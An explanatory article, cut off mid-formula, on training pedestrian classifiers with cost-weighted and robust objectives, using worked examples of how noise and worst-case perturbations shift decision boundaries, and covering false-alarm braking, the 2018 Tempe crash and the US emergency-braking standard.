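# Training Classifiers to Err on the Safe Side: Robust Objectives, Decision Boundaries and Pedestrian Detection

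## What a pedestrian classifier decides, and what a robust objective changes

A pedestrian classifier takes a small image, typically a patch of a picture from a car's camera, and labels it "pedestrian" or "clear". Missing a pedestrian has very different consequences on a road from reporting one who isn't there. Training a classifier to err on the safe side means training it to label doubtful patches "pedestrian".

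Engineers can make a classifier err on the safe side in two ways, which they can combine. They can make one kind of error count for more during training, or they can train the classifier on altered copies of its images, such as copies with added noise. Researchers call what the second method minimises a robust objective. Both methods apply to any classifier for which one kind of error is especially serious, such as a program that reads medical scans.

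### From a patch to an answer

The classifier is usually a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic operations whose result depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. The network takes the pixel values of the patch and outputs a score between 0 and 1, which is the probability it assigns to "pedestrian". A threshold turns the score into an answer. With the threshold at 0.5, a patch with a score of 0.62 counts as a pedestrian and one with a score of 0.41 counts as clear.

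Duke University's *pedestrian detection* notes describe a classic design in which each patch measures 64 by 128 pixels. A greyscale patch has 8,192 brightness values, so it is a point in a space of 8,192 dimensions. The classifier divides this space into a "pedestrian" region and a "clear" region. The decision boundary between them is the set of inputs whose score equals the threshold. Suppose someone darkens a good photograph of a pedestrian step by step until it is black. If the classifier is right at both ends, the series crosses the boundary somewhere in between.

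Google's machine learning course uses a two-by-two table to compare a classifier's answers with the truth. Two of the four outcomes are correct. A miss, or false negative, is an answer of "clear" when a pedestrian is present. A false alarm, or false positive, is a report of a pedestrian where there is none. Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, call avoiding misses the main objective in automated driving, though they add that false alarms scattered at random over a scene also disrupt the driving system. The cost ratio c quantifies the difference in severity as the cost of a miss divided by the cost of a false alarm.

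Doubtful patches are common in traffic. Dollár, Wojek and colleagues, in *Pedestrian Detection* (2009), marked 350,000 pedestrian boxes in video from a car driving around Los Angeles. About 68% of the boxes were between 30 and 80 pixels tall, and more than 70% of the pedestrians were at least partly hidden in at least one frame. A car travelling at 55 km/h is about 1.5 seconds from a person who appears 80 pixels tall, so a system that reacts only to large, clear figures may react too late.

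### Training by average loss

Training sets the classifier's parameters using patches that people have labelled "pedestrian" or "clear" and a loss function, which turns the classifier's output and the true label into a penalty. The simplest is the 0–1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. It works poorly for training because a tiny change in one parameter almost never flips an answer, so the loss rarely shows which way to adjust that parameter. Most networks train instead on the cross-entropy loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the true label. For a patch with a pedestrian in it, a score of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, a score of 0.5 gives 0.69 and a score of 0.1 gives 2.30.

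The training program computes the average loss over a batch of patches, works out how that average would change with each parameter, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the average. It repeats these steps many thousands of times.

Ordinary cross-entropy training penalizes missed pedestrians and false alarms equally. A score of 0.1 on a pedestrian and a score of 0.9 on an empty patch each give a loss of 2.30. Training also computes the loss only on images as the camera recorded them, not on versions with a little more sensor noise or slightly poorer light. The decision boundary can therefore pass very close to a training example without increasing the loss, as long as the example itself gets a good score.

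### Three kinds of risk

Statisticians call the expected loss of a classifier its risk. Write X for an input, Y for its true label, f(X) for the classifier's output and φ(f(X), Y) for the loss. E stands for the average over all the pairs of inputs and labels that the classifier may meet in use. The natural risk is

natural risk = E[ φ( f(X), Y ) ]

Nobody can compute this exactly, since nobody has all the future patches. Training minimises the average over the labelled collection in its place.

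Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019), in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*, introduced a risk that replaces each input with a randomly altered version of it:

statistically robust risk = E[ φ( f(X′), Y ) ], with X′ a random draw from p( · | X )

Here p( · | X ) is the perturbation distribution, from which we draw an altered version X′ of the input X. A common choice is Gaussian noise, which adds an independent random number with mean 0 and standard deviation s to every pixel. E now averages over these perturbations as well as over inputs and labels. X′ keeps the label of the original patch, since a patch that shows a pedestrian still shows one after some noise is added.

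The adversarial risk, which is older and far better known, takes the worst altered version instead of a random one:

adversarial risk = E[ max φ( f(X + δ), Y ) ], with the maximum over all changes δ of size at most ε

Here δ is a change to the pixel values, and ε is the limit on its size, which is often measured as the largest change to any single pixel. This risk suits situations where an opponent studies the classifier and picks the most damaging change within the limit.

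The natural risk is the statistically robust risk with zero noise. If s is 0, the random number for every pixel is 0, so X′ always equals X and the second formula becomes the first.

An example with invented scores shows how far the three risks can differ. One patch contains a pedestrian and has only five possible altered versions, all equally probable and within ε of the original. Classifier A gives the original patch a score of 0.90, for a loss of 0.11, which is the patch's contribution to the natural risk. It gives the altered versions scores of 0.92, 0.85, 0.70, 0.60 and 0.30, for losses of 0.08, 0.16, 0.36, 0.51 and 1.20. The average of these five losses, 0.46, is the patch's contribution to the statistically robust risk, and the largest, 1.20, is its contribution to the adversarial risk. Under the 0–1 loss with a threshold of 0.5, the three contributions would be 0, 0.2 and 1, because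 classifier A is right on the original and wrong on one of the five altered versions.

Two more imaginary classifiers, B and C, give other scores to the same images:

| Classifier | Score on the original | Scores on the five altered versions | Natural loss | Average loss over the altered versions | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.92, 0.85, 0.70, 0.60, 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.46 | 1.20 |
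| B | 0.88 | 0.88, 0.88, 0.88, 0.86, 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.92 |
| C | 0.75 | 0.75, 0.74, 0.72, 0.70, 0.65 | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.43 |

On this patch alone, A is best by the natural risk, B by the statistically robust risk and C by the adversarial risk, so the choice of objective can lead to a different classifier even when the network and the labelled patches stay the same. B does only slightly worse than A on the original patch. C does considerably worse there, but it does not do very badly on any version of the patch. Tail objectives, which average only the worst fraction of the random changes, lie between the average and the worst case. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes a training method that covers the whole range.

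Wang and colleagues point out that, because an average can never exceed a maximum, the statistically robust risk is at most as large as the adversarial risk whenever all the random changes stay within the adversary's limit. Gaussian noise, the most common kind, has no upper limit, so the guarantee does not strictly hold for it.

### Where the idea comes from

The statistically robust risk grew out of a method for testing trained networks. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2019), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, estimated the probability that a random change to a single input makes the network fail. Wang and colleagues averaged over all inputs to get one figure for the whole network, and replaced the yes-or-no failure with a smooth loss so that the figure could serve as a training objective. In practice, training on it means applying a fresh random change to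 each image before an otherwise ordinary training step. Researchers had been adding noise to training data since at least the 1980s. Wang and colleagues added an account of which risk this practice minimises, and a case for measuring the same risk at test time.

The argument for considering random changes over worst-case ones is that cars mostly contend with imperfect sensors and rarely with an attacker. Some risk is then acceptable, provided failures are improbable enough. Houben, Abrecht and colleagues (2021) draw a similar distinction in *Inspect, Understand, Overcome*, a survey of safety methods written largely by authors from the German car industry and research institutes. They consider robustness to weather, noise and lighting highly relevant to safety, while robustness to deliberate attacks may be more a question of security. Wang and colleagues give an example from medical scans,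 in which a network withstands every permitted change on 80% of scans, but random noise often fools it on the other 20%. They would prefer a network that is right under 95% of random changes overall, even if far fewer of its scans are safe from the worst case. They present their risk as a complement to the adversarial one.

Their remark about pedestrians takes up only a few lines. They write that training on the statistically robust risk has a "smoothing" effect on the decision boundaries compared with training on the natural risk. They say this lets a classifier take "conservative actions when the input is close to potentially problematic regions", and give the example of a self-driving car that must avoid false negatives when detecting pedestrians. They neither prove this nor test it on pedestrians. Their experiments used handwritten digits and small photographs of everyday objects and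 animals, with the digit 8 standing in for the class that is harmful to miss.

The remark also leaves out a step, because the formula for the statistically robust risk treats "pedestrian" and "clear" alike. Noise spreads every labelled example over its surroundings, and the boundary ends up where the two classes balance. With enough noise, a few unusual pedestrians surrounded by many similar-looking patches of empty road could be classified as "clear", which would increase misses. The caution has to come from a loss that penalizes a miss more than a false alarm. Noise can then extend the higher penalty to the area around each pedestrian example.

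Few researchers have taken this approach. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for robustness to random changes, counts only four studies that aim to train for it, including the one by Wang, Webb and Rainforth. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026) proposes a further method, which raises a lower bound on the probability that a classifier withstands a random change.

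### Classifying patches and finding them

All of this assumes that the patch has already been cut out. A car's camera delivers whole street scenes, and a program called a detector has to find any number of people in them, at unknown places and sizes. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (Birchfield, 2026) builds a simple detector from a patch classifier. The program slides a window over the picture, scores the contents at every position and keeps the windows that score above a threshold. It then merges duplicates, because a good match produces a cluster of high scores around it. To find larger objects, it repeats the search on shrunken copies of the picture. In Birchfield's demonstration, with two artificial faces in one scene, 60 windows passed the threshold and merging reduced them to two, both close to the true positions. Although the patch classifier had scored 100% on its own test, the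 detector still produces misses and false alarms on other scenes, depending on the threshold and other settings.

Newer detectors organise the search differently. Two-stage detectors first propose a modest number of promising regions and then classify each one, so they miss any pedestrian outside those regions, however cautious the classifier is. One-stage detectors predict boxes, classes and confidence scores in a single pass. *Automatic Labelling for Low-Light Pedestrian Detection* (2025) also notes the growing use of transformers, a newer type of network.

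A detector also has to put its box in the right place. Feifel and colleagues count a pedestrian as found only if some box has a confidence score above the threshold and an overlap with the true box above 0.5. Overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. A box 40 pixels wide that has the correct size and vertical position but sits 15 pixels too far to the left shares 25 pixels of width with the true box out of a combined 55, so its overlap is 0.45. If no other box fits better, this counts as both a miss and a false alarm, even though the detector responded to the person.

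For these reasons, a better patch classifier does not guarantee a better detector. Dollár and colleagues found that several pedestrian detectors ranked differently on cropped windows than on full images. Two of the methods had learned to use artefacts at the edges of the cropped training windows, which improved their results on cropped windows but not on full images. The same caution applies to robust objectives. Houben and colleagues found in 2021 that researchers had tested most loss functions designed for robustness on small image-classification datasets, but very few rigorously on object detection.

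The number of windows also affects how many false alarms a cautious classifier raises. A picture of 640 by 480 pixels holds 203,681 positions for a window of 64 by 128, at a single scale. If the classifier raises a false alarm on one empty window in 10,000, it will raise about 20 per picture before merging. A shift of the boundary towards "pedestrian" that looks negligible on single patches could therefore produce many false detections in a street scene. So when does smoothing the boundary make a classifier safer, and how much does it increase false alarms and reduce accuracy?

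## Pricing a missed pedestrian against a false alarm

Before changing how a classifier trains, engineers have to choose the cost ratio c, which determines how probable a pedestrian must be before the classifier should report one.

### From the cost ratio to a threshold

Take one false alarm as the unit of cost, so that a miss costs c, and suppose that correct answers cost nothing. Let p be the probability that a patch contains a pedestrian. The answer "clear" is wrong with probability p, so its expected cost is c × p. The answer "pedestrian" is wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is 1 − p. "Pedestrian" is at least as cheap as "clear" when

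1 − p ≤ c × p, which rearranges to p ≥ 1 / (1 + c)

| Cost ratio c | Lowest probability at which to answer "pedestrian" |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 9.1% |
| 100 | 0.99% |

If p is 0.2 and c is 10, answering "clear" has an expected loss of 2 and answering "pedestrian" has an expected loss of 0.8. The classifier should therefore report a pedestrian, even though four out of five such patches contain none.

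The rule works only if the scores are calibrated probabilities. About one in five patches with a score of 0.2 must contain a pedestrian, and this must hold on the street, where pedestrians may be much rarer than in the training collection. At c = 100, the decision depends on distinguishing a probability of 0.5% from one of 2%, and checking scores that low requires a great many patches.

### Building the cost ratio into the loss

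Engineers can also put c into training. A weighted cross-entropy loss multiplies the loss on every pedestrian patch by c and leaves the loss on empty patches alone, which has the same effect as putting c copies of each pedestrian patch into the collection. Write q for the score that the network gives to a group of similar patches, of which a share p contain pedestrians. Their average loss is

L(q) = − c × p × ln q − (1 − p) × ln(1 − q)

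The loss is lowest where its slope is zero:

c × p / q = (1 − p) / (1 − q), so q = c × p / (c × p + 1 − p)

With c = 1 this gives q = p, so ordinary training pushes the score towards the true probability. With c = 10, patches with p = 0.2 get a score of 0.71. The score reaches 0.5 when c × p = 1 − p, or p = 1/(1 + c). Using the usual threshold of 0.5 on a network trained with weight c therefore gives the same answers as using a threshold of 1/(1 + c) on an unweighted network.

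The derivation assumes that the network can reach the best score for every kind of patch, and real networks only come close. By the same derivation, a team that trains with a weight of 10 and also lowers the threshold to 9.1% counts c twice. Its classifier will report pedestrians from a probability of 1/(1 + c²), or 0.99%, as if a miss were 100 times as bad as a false alarm.

### How false alarms add up

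With a high enough c, a classifier that follows the rule reports a pedestrian almost everywhere. The harm from false alarms limits how high c should be, and false alarms accumulate quickly in a moving car. *A Full-Stage Refined Proposal Algorithm for Suppressing False Positives* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls them one of the most persistent problems in pedestrian detection and lists unnecessary braking among their effects.

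A camera that takes 10 frames a second takes 36,000 an hour. A classifier that raises a false alarm on 0.1% of frames therefore raises 36 an hour, or one every 100 seconds. At c = 100, these false alarms count as much as missing one pedestrian every 2.8 hours.

One remedy is to brake only after several consecutive detections. If errors in different frames were independent, two false alarms in a row would occur about once in a million frames, or once in 28 hours of driving. Three in a row would occur about once in 28,000 hours.

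Errors in neighbouring frames are strongly correlated because the frames show nearly the same scene. A shadow that looks like a person in one frame will probably look like one a tenth of a second later. Suppose each false alarm has a 90% chance of recurring in the next frame. The 36 false frames an hour then come in about 3.6 runs, each lasting ten frames on average, and 81% of the runs reach a third frame. Requiring three detections would still leave about three false brakings an hour.

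Recorded errors can last much longer than that. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a tracking program that reported a nonexistent object 20 to 25 m ahead of a car for 19 seconds, over 39 frames. No waiting period short enough to be useful would have filtered out this error.

The gain was also modest in a simulation by Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl (2025), in *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks*. Lidar measures distance with laser light. The researchers inserted phantom obstacles into what a simulated car perceived. Requiring an obstacle to be present for three consecutive frames before emergency braking cut false emergency braking by 63.7%, which is useful but far less than the thousandfold reductions expected if errors were independent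 from frame to frame.

Waiting for three detections in a row also brings back some of the misses that a low threshold was meant to prevent. If a classifier has a 90% chance of detecting a pedestrian in each frame, independently of the others, it detects them in three given consecutive frames only 73% of the time. Even when it detects them in the first three frames, the second and third add 0.2 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 2.8 m. Braking at 7 m/s², the car needs 13.8 m to stop. If it would have stopped just short of the pedestrian without the wait, it now hits them at about 22 km/h.

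### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo SUV, with its own experimental driving system. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, used the system's recorded data to reconstruct what it did.

Radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, and the system classified her as a vehicle. Using lidar, it then classified her as "other", meaning an unknown object, and as "vehicle" again. The label switched between those two several times from 3.8 to 2.7 seconds before impact, then changed to "bicycle", "other" and "bicycle" again. The system never classified her as a pedestrian, and its designers had made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

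The switching did more harm than any single wrong label. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the object's past positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road. It often predicted that she would stay where she was or, while the label remained "vehicle" or "bicycle", that she would travel along the next lane. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was about 74 m from the collision point. Braking at 7 m/s² from 72 km/h, it could have stopped in about 29 m, plus the distance travelled while the brakes built up force.

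The system recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact, and then, by design, did nothing for one second. Uber called this "action suppression" and told investigators it had added the pause because it was concerned that false alarms could set off extreme and unnecessary manoeuvres. During the pause, the system was meant to check the hazard or the human operator to take over, but the operator got no alert that the pause had begun. The car covered about 19 m in that second. When the pause ended, the system sounded an alert and planned only a gradual slowdown, and the car hit the woman at 63 km/h. Uber had not designed the system to brake hard just to soften a collision it could no longer avoid.

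Uber had in effect given heavy weight to avoiding false alarms and relied on the operator to catch what the system missed. The operator had been streaming a television show on a phone and looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB also criticised Uber's poor safety culture and weak oversight of its operators, so the pause alone does not explain the crash.

Volvo's simulations give some idea of how much the pause mattered. The SUV came with Volvo's own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo modelled 20 variants of the woman's path and found that its system would have started braking 1.4 seconds before impact, only 0.2 seconds before Uber's system detected the emergency. In 17 variants the car avoided her, because slowing down gave her time to get clear. In the other three it hit her at less than 16 km/h. The simulations assumed ideal sensors,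 which favours Volvo's system.

After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's history when the object's label changes, and to brake as hard as its limits allow even when braking can only reduce the force of a collision.

Ganiuly and colleagues reproduced a similar failure in a simulation of a car following another vehicle on a highway. They made the lead vehicle vanish from the car's perception for short periods. When it was missing for more than 0.4 seconds, 27.3% of runs ended in a collision, compared with none when perception worked normally. The braking system treated the reappearing vehicle as a new object and began to brake 0.6 seconds late on average. These results show that a miss of a few frames can be enough to cause a crash, but they don't give a collision rate for missed pedestrians because they come from deliberately inserted errors involving a lead vehicle at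 highway speed.

### Braking for nothing

Phantom obstacles caused no collisions in the same simulation, but they triggered emergency braking in 41.8% of highway runs. In 38.7% of the runs with emergency braking, the gap between vehicles then fell below 1.2 seconds. On a real road, the driver behind might not be able to stop in time.

Owners of ordinary cars have reported this kind of braking. On 21 February 2022 the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA (2022), opened an investigation into an estimated 1.73 million Honda Accords and CR-Vs after 278 complaints of unexpected automatic braking, about one for every 6,200 vehicles. Drivers described sudden braking with nothing apparent in front of them.

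In April 2024 NHTSA (2024) upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage of investigation, listing 1,294 reports. It also added newer model years and counted 47 crashes and 93 injury incidents that might be related. Honda responded that some customers may have misunderstood the system, according to the summary that the complaints website CarComplaints.com reproduces under *Forward Collision Avoidance*. NHTSA's parallel investigation into the Honda Insight and Passport had recorded 475 reports and three crashes when it reached the same stage.

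These are all allegations, and they cover unexplained braking regardless of what the system took for an obstacle. They are still good evidence that false alarms are more than annoyances. If some unnecessary braking leads to crashes with injuries, the average cost of a false alarm includes a share of those injuries, so c has to be lower.

### What the US rule requires

The United States has written both kinds of error into a safety standard without giving a cost ratio. Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 127, or FMVSS 127, covers automatic emergency braking on new cars and light trucks. Under the text in the eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, the online edition of US federal regulations, a car must warn the driver and brake for pedestrians at speeds between 10 and 73 km/h. On a test track it must not touch the mannequin in any of these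 situations:

| Mannequin | Speed of the car | Light |
|---|---|---|
| Adult crossing from the right at 5 km/h | 10–60 km/h | Daylight and dark |
| Adult crossing from the left at 8 km/h | 10–60 km/h | Daylight |
| Child crossing from behind two parked cars at 5 km/h | 10–50 km/h | Daylight |
| Adult standing in the car's path, facing away | 10–55 km/h | Daylight and dark |
| Adult walking ahead in the same direction at 5 km/h | 10–65 km/h | Daylight and dark |

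The standard tests for false alarms by having the car drive over a steel plate like those used to cover roadworks, and pass between two parked cars. Both tests are run in daylight at 80 km/h. The system must not add 0.25 g or more of braking to whatever the driver applies.

Neither situation contains anything that resembles a person, so a car whose classifier mistook lamp posts for pedestrians could pass both. The standard therefore gives manufacturers much more reason to avoid misses than to avoid false pedestrian alarms. It also tests for misses only on dry roads without rain or fog, which leaves out many of the doubtful images that c is meant to be used to decide.

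The standard is not yet binding. In November 2024, NHTSA responded to petitions for changes by making small corrections and denying the other requests (*Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, Federal Register, 2024). The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a carmakers' association, then asked a federal appeals court to review the rule. That case was on hold in spring 2026, according to the law firm Nelson Mullins' *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*.

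Most manufacturers have to comply from 1 September 2029. In a press release on 24 November 2026, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, NHTSA proposed moving the date to 1 September 2031. Despite the title, the extension is only a proposal, open to comment for 60 days after its formal publication. NHTSA said that in preliminary tests, 2025 models had difficulty consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. It also asked for data on false-positive braking and the risks of unexpected braking, which is needed to estimate c.

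Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called the delay unnecessary and dangerous to road users (Perez, 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*). Nearly all new light vehicles in the US already have automatic emergency braking, so the dispute is about how well it must work. IIHS, which US insurers fund, credits a voluntary agreement among 20 manufacturers for this wide adoption (*Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment*, 2026).

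### Why one cost ratio does not fit every pedestrian

So far c has been a single number, but the cost of a miss depends on where the person is. At 50 km/h, a pedestrian two seconds ahead is 28 m away, while one 80 m away is almost six seconds ahead. Kaul and colleagues measure the seriousness of an error by the braking it calls for. For someone standing in the car's path, their equations reduce to

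a = v² / ( 2 × (R − v × t) )

Here a is the deceleration the car needs, v its speed, R the distance to the person and t the system's reaction time, which they set at 0.3 seconds. For the pedestrian at 28 m, the car must brake at 4.1 m/s². If the classifier misses that person for one more second, the required deceleration rises to 9.9 m/s², about the most a car can manage on a dry road. For the pedestrian at 80 m, the same one-second miss raises it from 1.3 to 1.6 m/s², which is still gentle braking.

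Missing the distant pedestrian for a second therefore does very little harm, provided the classifier finds them soon afterwards. A team might set c at 100 for people in the car's path and less than two seconds away, and at 10 for those further off, giving thresholds of 0.99% and 9.1%. Alternatively, it could weight each pedestrian's training loss by the danger they are in. Some developers, including the makers of the experimental braking system SMIRK, set separate limits on the two error rates instead of choosing c.

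False alarms also differ in severity. Kaul and colleagues score each one by how much speed the car would lose in braking for it, and the one that lasted 19 seconds would have slowed the car by 26 km/h in total. In two large driving datasets, between 65% and 93% of the errors they examined, including both misses and false alarms, fell below the thresholds they chose for a critical error. Most of the objects were not pedestrians, and they present the scores as a way to find errors worth studying, not as a replacement for driving tests. Even so, if every error of the same kind counts equally in training, much of the training will go toward errors that hardly matter.

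A false alarm does much less harm if the car eases off the accelerator than if it makes an emergency stop, so c is higher for easing off and the threshold for it can be lower. Ganiuly and colleagues similarly made their simulated car slow down whenever its perception became unstable. Collisions after the lead vehicle vanished fell from 27.3% to 9.4% of highway runs, and the average journey took 6.8% longer.

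## How average, worst-case and tail objectives move the boundary

The cost ratio c changes a classifier's answers only where the label is uncertain. If every patch plainly showed either a pedestrian or an empty road, every probability would be 0 or 1, and thresholds of 50% and 0.99% would give the same answers. Perturbations create uncertainty because a noisy patch that looks like an empty road may originally have shown a pedestrian. The closer it lies to real pedestrian patches, the more likely this is. The cost ratio then determines how much of the uncertain region the classifier labels "pedestrian".

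### Noise blurs the two classes

Let g₁(x) be the density of pedestrian patches at x, meaning how often they occur near that point, and let g₀(x) be the density of clear patches. Random noise moves every patch a little, which spreads both densities out:

G₁(x) = ∫ g₁(u) p(x | u) du and G₀(x) = ∫ g₀(u) p(x | u) du

Here p(x | u) is the perturbation distribution, the density with which noise turns the patch u into x. G₁ is a blurred copy of g₁.

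The loss on a perturbed patch depends only on the perturbed patch X′ and its label Y. The statistically robust risk is therefore the plain average loss over pairs (X′, Y), and these pairs follow the blurred densities. Wang and colleagues use this step to prove a result about how well training carries over to new data, but it also locates the boundary. Minimising the statistically robust risk on the original patches is the same task as minimising the natural risk on blurred ones. If a miss costs c, the best classifier answers "pedestrian" wherever

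c × G₁(x) ≥ G₀(x)

This is again the rule p ≥ 1/(1 + c), with p now the share of pedestrians at x after blurring. It assumes the classifier can represent any boundary.

A real training set has finitely many patches, and Gaussian noise turns each one into a bell-shaped hill of width s. Suppose x is at distance s from a clear patch and 2s from a pedestrian patch. The clear patch contributes e^(−1/2), or 0.61, to the density at x, and the pedestrian patch contributes e^(−2), or 0.14. At c = 1 the classifier outputs "clear". At c = 10 the pedestrian patch's contribution counts as 1.4, and the output becomes "pedestrian". If there were three clear patches at distance s, their combined contribution of 1.8 would exceed 1.4 and the output would be "clear" again.

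Wang and colleagues point out that Olivier Chapelle and colleagues proposed an equivalent training method in 2001 for a different purpose. Chapelle's group added noise to the training data to better estimate where future inputs would lie. Noise in training can therefore help even when the test images have none.

### A strip of pedestrians on a line

The simplest example has inputs spread evenly along a line. Inputs between −a and a are pedestrians, and all others are clear. Without noise, the best classifier puts its boundaries at −a and a for every value of c, because every input's class is certain.

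Now add Gaussian noise with standard deviation s. Since the original inputs lie evenly on the line, the original of a noisy input x has a Gaussian distribution centred on x. The probability that it was a pedestrian is

P(x) = Φ( (x + a)/s ) − Φ( (x − a)/s )

where Φ(z) is the probability that a Gaussian number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is below z. P is highest at the centre of the strip, where it equals 2Φ(a/s) − 1. For a = 0.5s this is 0.38. At c = 1 the classifier needs a probability of at least 0.5, so it answers "clear" everywhere and misses every pedestrian on the line.

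Solving P(x) = 1/(1 + c) for x gives the new half-width of the pedestrian region:

| Cost ratio c | Half-width when a = 0.5s | Half-width when a = s |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | region disappears | 0.93s |
| 10 | 1.77s | 2.33s |
| 100 | 2.81s | 3.33s |

With equal costs, the noise erases the narrow strip and slightly shrinks the wider one, but it adds a margin around both when the costs are unequal. At c = 100, the narrow strip grows to more than five times its original width.

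Smoothing therefore makes a classifier cautious only when the costs are unequal. Wang and colleagues explain the weighted loss similarly. They argue that a classifier should not confidently rule out the problem class near known examples of it, because a noisy input might then incur the heavy penalty.

Saving a smaller region requires a higher cost ratio c. For a = 0.5s, any c above 1.6 is enough. For a = 0.1s, the probability at the centre is only 0.08, so c must exceed 11.6.

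The margin also depends on the shape of the noise. If the noise is spread evenly over all changes up to a size r, the margin around a wide strip is r × (c − 1)/(c + 1), which can never exceed r. With Gaussian noise, the margin has no such limit and grows slowly with c. Wang and colleagues suggest that engineers who worry about large perturbations use a Cauchy distribution, which produces large changes far more often than a Gaussian does. With Cauchy noise of scale s, the strip with a = s would reach a half-width of 8.0s at c = 100, compared with 3.3s for Gaussian noise.

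### The worst change on the same line

Under the adversarial risk, a pedestrian input counts as correctly classified only if the classifier labels every input within ε of it "pedestrian". A clear input counts as a false alarm if the classifier labels any input within ε of it "pedestrian".

Suppose the classifier's pedestrian region has half-width b, somewhere between a − ε and a + ε. Pedestrians further than b − ε from zero count as misses, and clear inputs nearer than b + ε count as false alarms. Adding up both sides of the line, the total cost is

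2c × (a + ε − b) + 2 × (b + ε − a)

Widening the region slightly lowers the first term c times as fast as it raises the second. If c is above 1, widening therefore lowers the total until b = a + ε. At that point, no permitted change can move a pedestrian outside the region, and widening further would only add false alarms. The region grows by exactly ε, whether c is 2 or 1,000. If c = 1, the changes in the two terms cancel, so every b in the range gives the same total.

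Keeping the region at half-width a + ε costs 4ε, all of it from false alarms. Answering "clear" everywhere costs 2ac. The region therefore survives only if 2ac is greater than 4ε, or

c × a > 2ε

Under the worst-case objective with ε = 1 and a = 0.5, the region disappears unless c is above 4, and its half-width is 1.5 for every c above 4. Under Gaussian noise with s = 1, the same strip would have a half-width of 1.77 at c = 10 and 2.81 at c = 100. So c determines only whether the region exists under the worst-case objective, while under Gaussian noise it also determines how far the region reaches.

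### Two overlapping classes

The classes in the strip example have sharp edges, but real classes overlap, as they do in this second example. Each input is again a single number. Pedestrians follow a bell curve with mean +1, clear inputs follow one with mean −1, and both have standard deviation σ = 0.5. The two classes are equally frequent, and c = 10. The classifier labels an input "pedestrian" if it lies to the right of a boundary t.

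For these curves the logarithm of g₁(x)/g₀(x) is 2x/σ². The natural boundary lies where c × g₁(t) = g₀(t), so

t = − σ² × ln c / 2 = − 0.25 × 2.303 / 2 = −0.29

Gaussian noise with s = 0.5 widens both curves. The variances add, so σ² becomes 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, and the boundary moves to −0.58.

In the worst case with ε = 0.25, a pedestrian counts as missed if it lies less than ε to the right of the boundary or anywhere to its left. This is equivalent to moving the whole pedestrian curve ε to the left. The clear curve likewise moves ε to the right, so the means become ±0.75 and the boundary is −0.29/0.75 = −0.38. In *Adversarial Classification*, García Trillos and Murray (2020) derive the general condition for one-dimensional inputs, which here is c × g₁(t + ε) = g₀(t − ε). The weighted pedestrian density ε to the right of the boundary must equal the clear density ε to the left.

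An engineer could also perturb only the pedestrians. The pedestrian curve then has mean 0.75, while the clear curve stays at −1. The curves cross at −0.125, and the cost ratio moves the boundary a further 0.25 × 2.303/1.75 = 0.33 to the left, to −0.45.

The error rates on unperturbed inputs follow from the areas under the two bell curves:

| Training objective, c = 10 | Boundary | Misses | False alarms |
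|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | −0.29 | 0.50% | 7.7% |
| Gaussian noise, s = 0.5 | −0.58 | 0.08% | 19.8% |
| Worst case, ε = 0.25 | −0.38 | 0.28% | 10.9% |
| Worst case, pedestrians only | −0.45 | 0.18% | 13.7% |

Every robust objective reduces misses and increases false alarms. If each miss counts as 10 and each false alarm as 1, this raises the total weighted error on unperturbed inputs. Per 1,000 inputs, the total is 64 for the natural classifier and 103 for the noise-trained one. If the inputs carry noise with s = 0.5, the noise-trained classifier does better, with a total of 202 compared with 250 for the natural one. The extra caution is therefore worthwhile only if the training perturbations resemble those that occur on the road.

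At c = 1, ln c is zero, so the first three boundaries are all at zero. Neither noise nor worst-case changes favour one class when the classes mirror each other. Perturbing only the pedestrians still moves the boundary to −0.125, because this treats the classes differently. For classes like these, moving the threshold of an ordinarily trained classifier would produce the same boundaries.

### From a line to a space of images

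In the 8,192-dimensional space of greyscale patches, noise with standard deviation s on every pixel moves a patch about s × √8,192, or 90.5s, in total, but only about s along any one direction. If the pedestrian region is a slab between two flat parallel surfaces, only movement across the slab matters, so the results for the strip apply unchanged.

A high cost ratio can preserve a pedestrian region that is narrow in one direction, but it hardly helps one that is small in every direction and surrounded by clear patches. Suppose pedestrians fill a ball and clear patches fill the space around it evenly. Nearly every noisy copy of the patch at the centre lands about 90.5s away, so at c = 1 the pedestrian region disappears unless the ball's radius is greater than that. Raising c to 100 lowers the limit only to 88.9s.

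Real images occupy a tiny part of the space of all possible pixel values, so these limits do not predict results for real cameras. The effect of blurring on a rare kind of pedestrian depends on which other patches lie nearby. Adding more examples of that kind to the training set would raise its density directly.

### A penalty on the length of the boundary

The worst-case objective has an exact geometric description in any number of dimensions. Bungert, García Trillos and Murray (2022), in *The Geometry of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification*, prove that

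adversarial risk = natural risk + ε × perimeter

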